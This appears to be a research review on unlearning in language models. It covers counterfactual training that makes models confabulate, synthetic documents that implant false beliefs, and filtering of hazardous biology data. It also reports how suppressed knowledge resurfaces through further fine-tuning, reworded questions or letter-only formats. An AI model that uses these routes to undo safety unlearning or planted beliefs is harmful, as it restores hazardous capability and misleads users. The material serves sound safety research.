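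Their own method, CiPO, replaces the whole chain of reasoning. The model generates a false answer and then a line of reasoning that leads to it, and training teaches it to prefer this pair to its current output. After each round, the researchers collect fresh answers from the partly trained model and use them as the new rejected examples, so that training targets new leaks as they appear. Ordinary training on the false examples alone produced almost no forgetting, much as in Mekala and colleagues' experiment, and a fixed set of rejected answers worked substantially worse than fresh ones.

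Li, Chen and Ding object to refusals because of over-refusal and because a consistent refusal can reveal what the developer removed. On the real people, CiPO avoided over-refusal, and accuracy on the retained half was 81%, slightly higher than before unlearning. The forgetting was much less complete, as the model still answered 32% of the forget-set questions correctly and had a leak score of 0.44. On a second reasoning model, the figures were 34% and 0.48. These results don't support Li, Chen and Ding's description of "completely removing knowledge" from the reasoning and the answer.

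They also report large advantages over older methods on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning traces. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors in the dataset, its score on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K fell from 62% to 59% with CiPO, but to zero with NPO and all three kinds of refusal training. Beating methods that do this much damage is weak evidence for CiPO, so the test with real people is more informative.

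CiPO probably also makes confabulation harder for a reader to spot. If a model only states, falsely, that someone was born in Lyon, a sceptical user has no reasoning to examine. CiPO trains the model to reach that false answer through a chain of plausible steps, which looks like evidence.

### The cost to other answers

Ye and colleagues compared counterfactual methods with the alternatives on RWKU, a benchmark of questions about 200 real public figures. They measured collateral damage as

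$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the fall in accuracy on forget-set questions and $\Delta_r$ the fall on retained ones. A cost of 0.5 means that the model lost one point of wanted knowledge for every two points of unwanted knowledge. They also ran the models on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark whose questions have nothing to do with the forgotten people. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B.

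| Model | Accuracy, forget set | Accuracy, retain set | Cost | HaluEval, no hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | – | 71% |
| Gradient ascent | 47% | 79% | 0.28 | 66% |
| NPO | 35% | 73% | 0.33 | 66% |
| Training on refusals | 52% | 74% | 0.44 | 85% |
| AltPO | 28% | 53% | 0.61 | 45% |
| Training on false passages | 62% | 53% | 1.30 | 38% |

Ordinary training on false passages was clearly the worst method, since it destroyed more wanted knowledge than unwanted. AltPO is harder to judge. It removed the most unwanted knowledge, and if each further point of forgetting destroys more wanted knowledge than the last, comparing methods by the ratio of wanted to unwanted knowledge lost is a little unfair to it. Its ratio was also close to the 0.54 that Ye and colleagues found for DPO with refusals. But the rise in hallucination is difficult to explain away. AltPO's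 score on unrelated questions fell by 25 points, while the scores for gradient ascent and NPO fell by about five.

Ye and colleagues compare this to over-refusal and call it "hallucination spillover", meaning that a model that learns to make things up about some people starts to do so elsewhere. The high score for refusal training is probably an artefact, because models that refuse too often seem to score higher on HaluEval. The pattern was also less clear on a second model, Mistral-7B, where HaluEval scores fell by ten points after DPO with refusals and by eleven after training on false passages, although AltPO still lowered them by 25.

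They trace part of the collateral damage to contradictions in the invented material. If one passage gives Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another gives Tokyo, the two push the weights in different directions. They found that nearly half of all pairs of counterfactual passages conflicted in this way, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages. When they made the false material consistent, accuracy on the forget set fell from 49% to 38%, with almost no further loss on the retain set. But the benefit disappeared if even a tenth of the contradictory passages were left in.

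AltPO deliberately trains on contradictory answers. Mekala and colleagues use them to keep the model from becoming sure of any one falsehood, but Ye and colleagues found that contradictions weaken forgetting. A developer may therefore have to choose between a consistent false story, which replaces the facts better but misleads users more convincingly, and contradictory falsehoods, which users or filters can catch. Ye and colleagues tested consistency only with ordinary training on passages, so it isn't clear how much consistent answers would help AltPO. Despite its contradictions, AltPO had the smallest side effects of the counterfactual methods they tried.

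### Attempts on hazardous biology

The names, birthplaces and parents of the people in TOFU and RWKU all have obvious substitutes, but knowledge of a scientific field is harder to replace. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that their method would carry over to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive terms and contains ideas as well as names. Gu and colleagues likewise argue that substitution depends on narrow facts about particular entities and doesn't extend naturally to a test as broad as WMDP.

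Synthetic document fine-tuning, a technique from Anthropic, looked more suitable. A developer trains a model on many machine-written documents that all take a false claim for granted, so that the model learns the claim much as it learned everything else. Anthropic's alignment team published a proof of concept in 2025 that included an application to unlearning. The team's tests suggested that the technique could teach a model all but the most implausible claims.

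O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) then tried something similar at scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They had trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous biology, and they expected that also teaching these models incorrect biology would make them safer. In the last stage of training, they added altered versions of the papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set, one with subtle errors and one with drastic errors.

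O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that the altered papers improved on filtering alone. The papers made the models slightly slower to pick up hazardous biology in later training, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests, the models' scores went up more often than down. This surprised the researchers, because false statements shouldn't be able to teach a model true ones.

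They offer two explanations. The first is that the altered papers still contained a lot of biology, so training on them may have tuned the models to the subject and helped them exploit regularities in the test questions. This is plausible, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. In that case the models got better at guessing without gaining any hazardous knowledge. The second is that they altered each paper separately, without an overall plan, and so probably failed to give the models a coherent false belief. Ye and colleagues' later finding about contradictions supports this explanation, although it comes from biographies rather than biology.

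The experiment is a limited test of unlearning because the filtered models already lacked most of the hazardous knowledge, which left the altered papers little to overwrite. The negative result shows that this sort of false material added nothing useful beyond what filtering had achieved. It doesn't settle whether a more coherent set of documents could displace biology that a model has already learned.

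### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Whether a taught falsehood replaces a fact depends on how the model uses it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims, most of them implanted in Llama 3.3 70B. They call a claim a "belief" if the model treats it like ordinary knowledge, and they measure how deep the belief is in three ways.

The researchers tested generality by checking whether the model applies the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F might be asked to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. To test robustness, the researchers warned the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also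 examined the model's internal activity with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones.

Researchers compared synthetic document fine-tuning with two approaches that take less compute. Stating the false claim in the model's instructions worked well until somebody challenged the claim, and then the model often dropped it. Editing particular weights had little effect on related tasks. Synthetic documents did much better. The false claims affected the code the models wrote and the estimates they made, and the models usually kept to the claims in debate, sometimes inventing supporting details to persuade their opponent. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference.

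The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. False reports of recent events, such as a country withdrawing its application to an international group, were easy to instill, but the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was not. A model would use the false law to solve physics problems but then identify it as an error when Slocum and colleagues asked what was wrong with a text that stated it.

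The probes also gave mixed results. Standard probes classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But when Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes to find implanted falsehoods, these detected all but the most plausible, which were false news about events after the model's training and some false news about earlier events. The researchers warn that the model didn't necessarily disbelieve the claims these probes detected, because the probes relied partly on quirks of the documents, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

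In one transcript, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model that had learned the false baking temperature, noted in its reasoning that 350°F was the common advice and then settled on 450°F. By the usual behavioural tests, the model had adopted the implanted claim, but it still contained the true fact. For unlearning, this means that a deep false belief can hide knowledge very effectively without removing it.

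It is hard to say how well these methods would work on hazardous biology. An obscure experimental detail appears in few documents, so a false version might be as easy to implant as false news was. A false version of a principle supported by the rest of biology would probably be harder to implant, as a false law of gravity was. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated claims and describe larger systems of connected beliefs as an open problem. Methods for measuring belief are also still being developed. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of Anthropic's earlier results, argues that the value of this work depends largely on finding good ones.

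### Plausible behaviour or misinformation?

Mekala and colleagues defend plausible false answers, arguing that any usable model normally gives them when asked about an unfamiliar name. They count gibberish in these cases as a loss of usefulness, and add that it can reveal that a developer has removed something. In their view, AltPO restores normal behaviour.

Gu and colleagues class the same behaviour, fabricating a substitute for forgotten content, as dishonest because it misleads readers more than openly admitting uncertainty does. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, argues that testing only whether the old answer has disappeared can reward confabulation, or a refusal that hides intact knowledge. It proposes "honest ignorance" as the goal, with separate training to suppress the answer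 and to teach selective refusal.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Mekala and colleagues accept that confident false answers are misinformation, and Gu and colleagues don't deny that a retrained model would hallucinate. Both are thinking mainly of an ordinary user who wants a correct answer, which is a different case from someone seeking help with a weapon. For the ordinary user, Gu and colleagues have the better argument. When a developer has to choose what the model will say about a deleted subject, a false statement has no advantage for that user over "I don't know", unless training on refusals would ruin the model's other answers.

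The case for AltPO depends on that exception, and the evidence is divided. On TOFU, the model's usefulness on other subjects scored 0.62 both before and after AltPO, while training towards refusals lowered it slightly. When Ye and colleagues used AltPO to make a model forget real people, its accuracy on retained questions fell from 92% to 53% and it hallucinated more about unrelated subjects. A model retrained without data on those people would have shown neither change, so in that test AltPO falls short of the standard its defenders chose.

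## How much of the removed knowledge is still there

A wrong or empty answer is weak evidence that a model has lost a fact. The model may store the fact in several places, suppress it late in its computation, or be able to work it out again from other facts. Trained refusals can also hide knowledge, as in the model that refused direct questions about real people but could still fill in the blanks.

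### Several routes to one fact

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied how individual neurons contribute to the facts a model recalls. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron can also contribute to several facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron helps produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

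Suppose a model can recall that rofecoxib is a painkiller from the drug's name, from the brand name Vioxx, or from the story of Merck withdrawing it. Training on questions that use the name rofecoxib may block the first route and leave the other two open. Disabling every neuron involved would block all three, but it would also damage what the model says about other drugs. Rathi and Radford (2026) likewise argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models are not organised in a way that suits precise removal of knowledge.

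### Answers suppressed late in processing

Shone and Dunlap's companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examined public models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. It concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the work, gives the main figures. Some of the models scored close to 25% when asked to pick a letter for each of WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

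Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR seem to let the answer form partway through the network and suppress it near the end. They do this by amplifying some neurons that are active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. That may also explain why these methods so often damage unrelated abilities, since those neurons affect every subject. In the other main group of models, cybersecurity text works like a trigger that disrupts the internal computation. RMU's loss trains the model to do much the same thing. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary letter test belonged to this group.

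Ranking an answer first takes much less knowledge than writing it. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and each wrong option one in ten million, it ranks the right answer first but will almost never write it. A model may also rank some right answers first because of their length or wording. Still, guessing would put the right answer first only a quarter of the time, so most of these models had probably kept much of the knowledge that their letter scores suggested they had lost.

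Further questioning can reveal such knowledge. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) found that between 72.8% and 84.3% of responses to adversarial questions leaked forgotten details about invented authors, compared with 87.5% for a model that had not unlearned anything. Microsoft Research summarises the study in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026).

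### Facts that follow from other facts

A model may lose a fact but still hold the facts needed to deduce it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still states that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can deduce from those two facts that it is a volcano.

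To measure how often this happens, they took facts from YAGO3-10, a public database of more than a million statements, most drawn from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikidata. Each statement links two things, as in "Paris is the capital of France". For each of two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they chose 200 facts that the model was confident about and trained the model to forget them. They then looked for chains of up to three connected facts that could lead back to each forgotten one.

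Wei and colleagues counted a connected fact only if the model still affirmed it with some confidence. They asked the model about each fact, with the options Yes, No and Unknown. They then adjusted the probabilities to match how often the model was right, and calculated the entropy over the three options. The model had to choose Yes with an entropy of at most 1 bit. For example, a fact with probabilities of 90% for Yes and 5% for each other option counts, because the entropy is about 0.57 bits. If the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%, the entropy is about 1.37 bits, which is too high.

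Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then acted as a judge. It saw only the connected facts and their entropies, and rated from 0 to 5 how firmly the forgotten fact followed from them. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in that rating:

$$\mathrm{UES} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\frac{f(G_e, e) - f(G'_e, e)}{f(G_e, e)}\right]$$

where $e$ is a forgotten fact, $G_e$ and $G'_e$ are the supporting facts that the model held before and after unlearning, and $f$ is the judge's rating. If the rating falls from 5 to 2, the score for that fact is 0.6. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculated the score in the usual way, from the model's confidence in the forgotten fact alone.

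The table gives some results for Llama-3-8B when training used the same question format as the test. "Added modules" means that training adjusted a small set of extra weights and left the original ones unchanged. The last column gives the share of nearby facts, irrelevant to the forgotten one, on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Method | Score from the fact alone | Score from connected facts | Nearby facts unchanged |
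|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 0.80 | 0.62 | 26% |
| Gradient ascent, added modules | 0.15 | 0.10 | over 99% |
| NPO, all weights | 0.23 | 0.10 | 96% |
| NPO, added modules | 0.69 | 0.59 | 94% |

Forgetting looked less complete in every comparison once the judge could use connected facts. Across both models, five methods and all the training formats, the forgetting score dropped by at least 20% in 33 of 40 comparisons, and by more than 30% in 27. Some of those percentages are large only because the starting score was very low. When the researchers trained Llama on plain sentences instead of questions, no method scored above 0.22 even on the forgotten fact alone, so testing that fact alone could not have overstated forgetting by much.

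Gradient ascent on all the weights scored well partly because it changed the model's answers to about three-quarters of the nearby facts, which destroyed much of the supporting evidence too. NPO with added modules looks like the exception because it scored high with little collateral damage. But on Qwen, the same method scored 0.06 on the fact alone and almost zero with connected facts.

One of the forgotten facts was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's entropy on that statement rose from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, which would usually count as success. But the model retained the statements that the architects were known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two. The inference is a reasonable guess rather than a deduction, since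 a property company can own buildings by many architects.

When Wei and colleagues admitted only facts that the model held with high confidence, the forgetting looked more successful, which means that the less certain facts, though weak evidence, had together been helping the judge. The judge seems fairly reliable. Its ratings on 50 facts correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students. Where they disagreed, the students had often missed a connection among 50 to 100 supporting facts, and the judge had sometimes missed an inference with several steps.

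The scores therefore measure what a capable reader could work out from the model's other answers. The small model might never draw the conclusion itself, and might still answer the direct question falsely. A retrained reference model would usually allow the same inference, so the fact that a reader can make it counts as a failure only if the goal is to make the knowledge inaccessible, rather than to delete particular documents.

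### Knowledge that stayed, or knowledge taught again

Researchers often test for residual knowledge by training the unlearned model a little more and checking whether the old answers return. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some of these tests add substantial new information to the model. If a researcher trains a model on texts about rofecoxib and it then describes the drug correctly, it may have learned the description from those texts. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds no standardised evaluation that reliably distinguishes suppressed behaviour from real forgetting.

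Researchers can test whether extra training recovers removed knowledge or teaches it again by giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. If only the unlearned model improves, it still had the knowledge, whereas equal improvement means the training taught both models. Such comparisons are rare for a broad subject like biology because they require a model retrained from scratch without that subject.

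### Models that never read the biology

O'Brien and colleagues made the comparison possible by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters, all with the same design and the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens. These include the filtered models to which they later gave altered biology papers. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For others, a program first removed documents that contained terms typical of hazardous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training, and they saw no loss of ability outside biology.

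They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to the model trained on the unfiltered data. Circuit breaking, which is related to RMU, trains small added modules so that the model's activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to the original one, while its activations on other text stay the same.

Circuit breaking and filtering at first looked about equally good on versions of WMDP-Bio that O'Brien and colleagues had corrected for guessable questions. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the model chose from a list, while filtering did slightly better, and reached chance level, when the model had to rate each answer separately. A developer could not have told from these scores alone which model lacked the knowledge.

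The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous biology. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, but the circuit-breaking models soon regained much of what they had apparently lost. The Wikipedia text can't have taught them the biology, because the filtered models were trained on the same text and didn't improve. This answers Feng and colleagues' objection for at least one method, because the knowledge had stayed in the weights and the extra training only disrupted whatever was suppressing it. A company could therefore undo the safeguard by accident when it trains the model further on its own documents.

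Filtering also held up much better when the further training was on the hazardous subject itself. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. They say this is still not very much in absolute terms, and it is less than a tenth of 1% of the models' original training text. But an unlearned model often only has to recover material that a filtered model would have to learn.

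### Using a passage without having learned it

Filtering removes what a model can recall but leaves its ability to use information that a search tool or a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models on them with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the model trained on unfiltered data.

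Circuit breaking did impair the models' answers, even when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. This is useful as a safeguard, and it helps explain why the method hides knowledge. Since the models had the information they needed, circuit breaking seems to disrupt how they handle the whole subject, whether the facts come from the weights or the prompt. That would explain low scores on the ordinary test without any loss of stored facts.

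### What filtering misses

Filtering pretraining data can also leave hazardous knowledge in a model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report that filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance. A model that had scored 30 points above chance would still score about 20 points above it. The filter may have missed some harmful documents, and the model could have inferred other answers from harmless science.

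Researchers have also studied filtering in models trained on proteins rather than text. These models read a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to predict hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and others, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with up to 3 billion parameters, leaving all viral proteins out of the training data for some of them.

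Filtering made the models worse at tasks about viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact. This gap widened with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. When the researchers filtered out only some virus families, the damage stayed mostly within those families, so there was little sign that the models could work out the missing material from related material that remained.

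Further training on the removed proteins brought even the largest filtered models back to the level of the unfiltered ones for about $80 of computing. This training supplied the very data that the filter had removed, so the recovery doesn't mean that the filtered models had kept the knowledge. Filtering therefore keeps a model ignorant only until someone trains it on the missing data. The cost rose with model size, and it excludes the work of finding suitable data, which is easy for proteins because most of the sequences are public.

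Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would also cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. For hazardous biology, getting that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

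The evidence is less clear for a third kind of model, which is trained on DNA. Scale, an AI company, and several research partners report that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of these models even after developers filter the training data.

### What would a filtered model say?

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are the closest thing available to a retrained reference for hazardous biology, but nobody knows whether they would abstain, produce noise or confabulate if asked an open question about it. The researchers didn't train the models to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and they tested biology only with multiple-choice questions, which don't show how the models would answer an open one.

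O'Brien and colleagues' models would probably confabulate in their present form, since they were trained on plenty of ordinary biology but not on when to decline. After training as chat assistants, they might decline questions about unfamiliar pathogens, as Gemma 2 did with unfamiliar names, or answer almost everything, as Zephyr-7B did. The models have been released, so other researchers could test this.

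## Tests that tell the outcomes apart

Most results on hazardous biology, including those for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, come from multiple-choice tests. Other tests examine what the model writes, but none distinguishes all the outcomes.

### What a score of 25% can mean

WMDP-Bio is usually scored by a program that compares the probabilities the model gives to the option letters and records the most probable letter as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. If a model puts 99.5% of its probability on an asterisk, 0.2% on B and 0.1% on each of A, C and D, the program records B, although the model would nearly always have written an asterisk. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that this scoring favours models that no longer write fluently. Gu and colleagues' NPO version of Zephyr-7B still scored 43.7% on MMLU, though it could answer hardly any general-knowledge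 questions in its own words.

Models that behave very differently can therefore get similar scores on WMDP-Bio. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a ReVa model that refused most open questions scored 30.6%, and an NPO model that had lost most of its general abilities scored 27.7%. In Li and colleagues' tests, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU, which can produce fluent falsehoods about rofecoxib. Small differences between scores also mean little, because a model that guesses at random on the 1,273 questions will score between about 22.6% and 27.4% 95% of the time.

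A model that lacks the knowledge can still do better than random guessing by using cues in how the answers are written. O'Brien and colleagues found that the longest option is right 46% of the time. They also showed three large models only the options, without the questions, and the models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. One model's training data ended before WMDP was published, so that model is unlikely to have memorised the test.

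All three models got the same 405 questions right without seeing them. If their successes had been independent, the overlap would have been about 180 questions, so the models were probably using the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions, leaving a corrected subset of 868. The table gives the scores of their own models.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The remaining 868 |
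|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Milder filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models scored about 40% on the full test even though their developers had removed hazardous biology from the training data, so chance (25%) is a poor estimate of what a model without hazardous knowledge would score. An unlearned model that scores 25% may have lost more than the hazardous facts, such as the ability to follow a biology question or to notice a suspiciously long answer. Zephyr-7B is a different model, so 40% isn't the right target for it, but a correction that assumes random guessing will overstate such models' knowledge. Even on the 868 questions, the filtered models stayed well above 25%, possibly because some shortcuts remain, general biology helps, or the filter missed some documents.

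Filtering might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 more documents in that format. Both gained about two points on the corrected subset, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

Their second subset, of 1,076 questions, prevents the model from comparing the options. The model sees only the question, and a program rates each possible answer by its average log-probability per token:

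$$s(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the question and $a_1,\dots,a_N$ are the tokens of the answer. Without the division by $N$, long answers would lose simply because they are long. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "both A and C" among the options. The filtered models fell to chance on this version, so comparing the options had probably accounted for much of their remaining advantage. Both subsets give a better measure of knowledge, but neither shows whether a model would abstain, confabulate or produce noise.

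### Refusals that disappear in multiple choice

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put all 3,668 WMDP questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, ordinary chat models that had not gone through unlearning. They asked each question in its usual multiple-choice form and again without the options, reworded where necessary. On the open questions, Llama refused in about 10% of its responses (ten per question) and Qwen in about 1% (eight per question).

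In the multiple-choice version, both models almost never refused. Llama chose a letter even for questions it had refused at least six times out of ten in the open-answer version, and it was right about as often on those as on questions it had never refused. Qwen refused too few questions to provide much evidence on this point.

The instruction to reply with a letter mattered more than the list of options. Nearly all of Llama's refusals begin with "I". On questions it usually refused, the probability that its reply would start with "I" was about 50% when the prompt gave the options without saying how to answer, and about 5% when the instruction was added.

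Epifantsev and colleagues traced part of the effect to the attention layers. In Llama, the choice of letter emerged around the middle layers, whereas in open answers the refusal built up gradually. When they switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters, the probability of "I" rose from under 1% to about 5%, and the probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 64%. They take this as causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing. The result supports this for Llama, but the effect is much smaller than that of removing the instruction, and Qwen showed no such recovery.

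Because the format suppresses refusals, it can't measure abstention, but it can reveal knowledge that a model has been trained to withhold. Gu and colleagues used it to find that a model trained to refuse had kept its WMDP-Bio score. The format is much less reliable for detecting knowledge that a method hides by disrupting the model's processing. O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-breaking models scored low until further training on unrelated text restored the answers.

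### An option to say "I don't know"

To measure abstention, Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, to multiple-choice questions, which said "Sorry, I don't know". Their NPO model chose it for 71.0% of questions and their SimNPO model for 57.2%. When the researchers replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California.", the rates were 71.1% and 57.2%. The models must therefore have been choosing E for some reason other than its wording, so these rates don't show how often they admit ignorance.

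One possible reason was that the extra option always came last, so Gu and colleagues repeated both versions with it placed randomly among the five options.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| Training on refusals (IDK+AP) | 22.36% | 19.61% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| GradDiff | 19.71% | 17.88% |
| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% |
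| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |

NPO chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time, both near the 20% expected from random choice among five options. If the test used all 1,273 questions, the 1.6-point gap is about one standard error (1.5 points). NPO's earlier preference for option E was therefore a preference for the position rather than for the answer "I don't know". Only the original model clearly preferred "I don't know" to the irrelevant sentence, by about six points.

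The irrelevant sentence also tests whether a model can interpret the options. A model that lacked only the relevant fact could still rule out a sentence about the weather in California as the answer to a question about viruses, and would guess among the other four. The original model rarely chose that sentence, but the unlearned models chose it almost as often as chance would predict, which suggests that they could no longer interpret the options. However, some of the effect may come from the five-option format itself, because the IDK+AP model chose the weather a fifth of the time even though that method left most of the biology intact.

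A model that avoids the "I don't know" option may still admit ignorance in conversation. Gu and colleagues' ReVa model refused 61% of open questions but chose "I don't know" in at most 7% of multiple-choice ones. Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment suggests this may be because the prompts for the five-option test also told the model to reply with a letter.

### Classifiers for refusals and gibberish

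When the model writes its own answers, the easiest test is to search them for refusals with a program. Gu and colleagues' program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I don't know" or a single word such as "sorry", "unknown" or "unclear". It would count "The drug's mechanism is unknown" as a refusal, although that sentence is a claim about pharmacology and is false if the drug is rofecoxib.

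Measured against a language model's judgements of 4,000 answers, the program found 90.6% of the refusals, and 87.6% of the answers it flagged were refusals. About 15% of the answers in the sample were refusals, judging by these figures and the program's false-positive rate. If a model refused only 1% of questions, about seven in ten of the answers the program flagged would be false alarms.

Gu and colleagues' two-round refusal rate also checks whether a refusal holds, but it doesn't distinguish between the other answers. A gibberish classifier can separate noise from the rest. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses one that sorts text into noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean text, with a reported accuracy of 97.36%. The score is the average probability the classifier assigns to "clean" over all the answers. A score of 0.5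 could mean that every answer is slightly garbled, or that half are perfect and half are meaningless.

The classifier probably counts "Sorry, I don't know", "A tasty supplement for energy" and a correct description of rofecoxib all as clean, so it would not distinguish between them. Mekala and colleagues' Forget Utility has the same weakness.

Simpler measures look for repetition. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) calculates the entropy of the word pairs and triples in an answer:

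$$F = -\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$$

where $f(k)$ is the share of pairs, or of triples, that are the $k$-th one. An answer that only repeats "here" contains a single pair and scores 0 bits, while one with ten different pairs scores about 3.3 bits for pairs. This catches the repetition that NPO and gradient ascent often cause, but it misses a jumble of random syllables, which is highly varied. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) treats greater variety of tokens as a sign of more readable text. That is a reasonable assumption for models that get stuck on one word, but a poor one for models trained towards maximum entropy.

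*Unlearning That Lasts* and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* measure repetition on general instructions, which would miss noise that appears only on the forgotten subject. The second paper also checks its forget-set answers for gibberish. But it cuts them off after 50 tokens because the correct answers are only one to four words long, so an answer that turned into gibberish later would pass.

### Checking answers against the facts

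To tell a confabulation from a correct answer, a test needs the correct answer for comparison. *R-TOFU* (2025) uses an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence implies another, to check whether the unlearned model's reply implies the correct answer. For example, "It is an anti-inflammatory drug for pain" implies that rofecoxib relieves pain. The energy supplement answer, "I don't know" and a row of asterisks don't, so all three get low entailment scores. A low score shows that the correct answer is missing from the reply, but not what has replaced it.

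Word overlap with the correct answers has the same weakness, and lower overlap can also mean that a model has moved further from the retraining standard. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses everything can have almost no overlap, while a retrained model would usually share some words with the correct answers.

A language model is a more flexible judge because it can recognise the old fact in new words, but it still needs answers to more than one version of the question. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which rewording the questions raised unlearned models' scores as much as tenfold. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* reports the worst result across direct, indirect and reversed questions and their rewordings. This is a sensible rule for knowledge, since one leak shows that some of it remains.

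*Distinguishable Deletion* uses judges that score fluency, hallucination and correctness separately, which comes closest to sorting answers into the right categories. But even perfect scoring can't show whether the model remembered a correct answer, guessed it by luck or inferred it from the "-coxib" in a drug's name. It also can't reveal knowledge that never appears in the answers.

### Agreement across repeated samples

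A test can also look for made-up answers without knowing the correct one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question about ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. They then calculate the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

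where $x$ is the question, $c$ is a group and $s$ is an answer in it. Suppose a model describes rofecoxib as a painkiller in ten different sentences, all equally probable. The entropy over sentences is 3.3 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero because they all mean the same thing. If five answers call it a supplement, three an antihistamine and two a fabric dye, the semantic entropy is about 1.5 bits.

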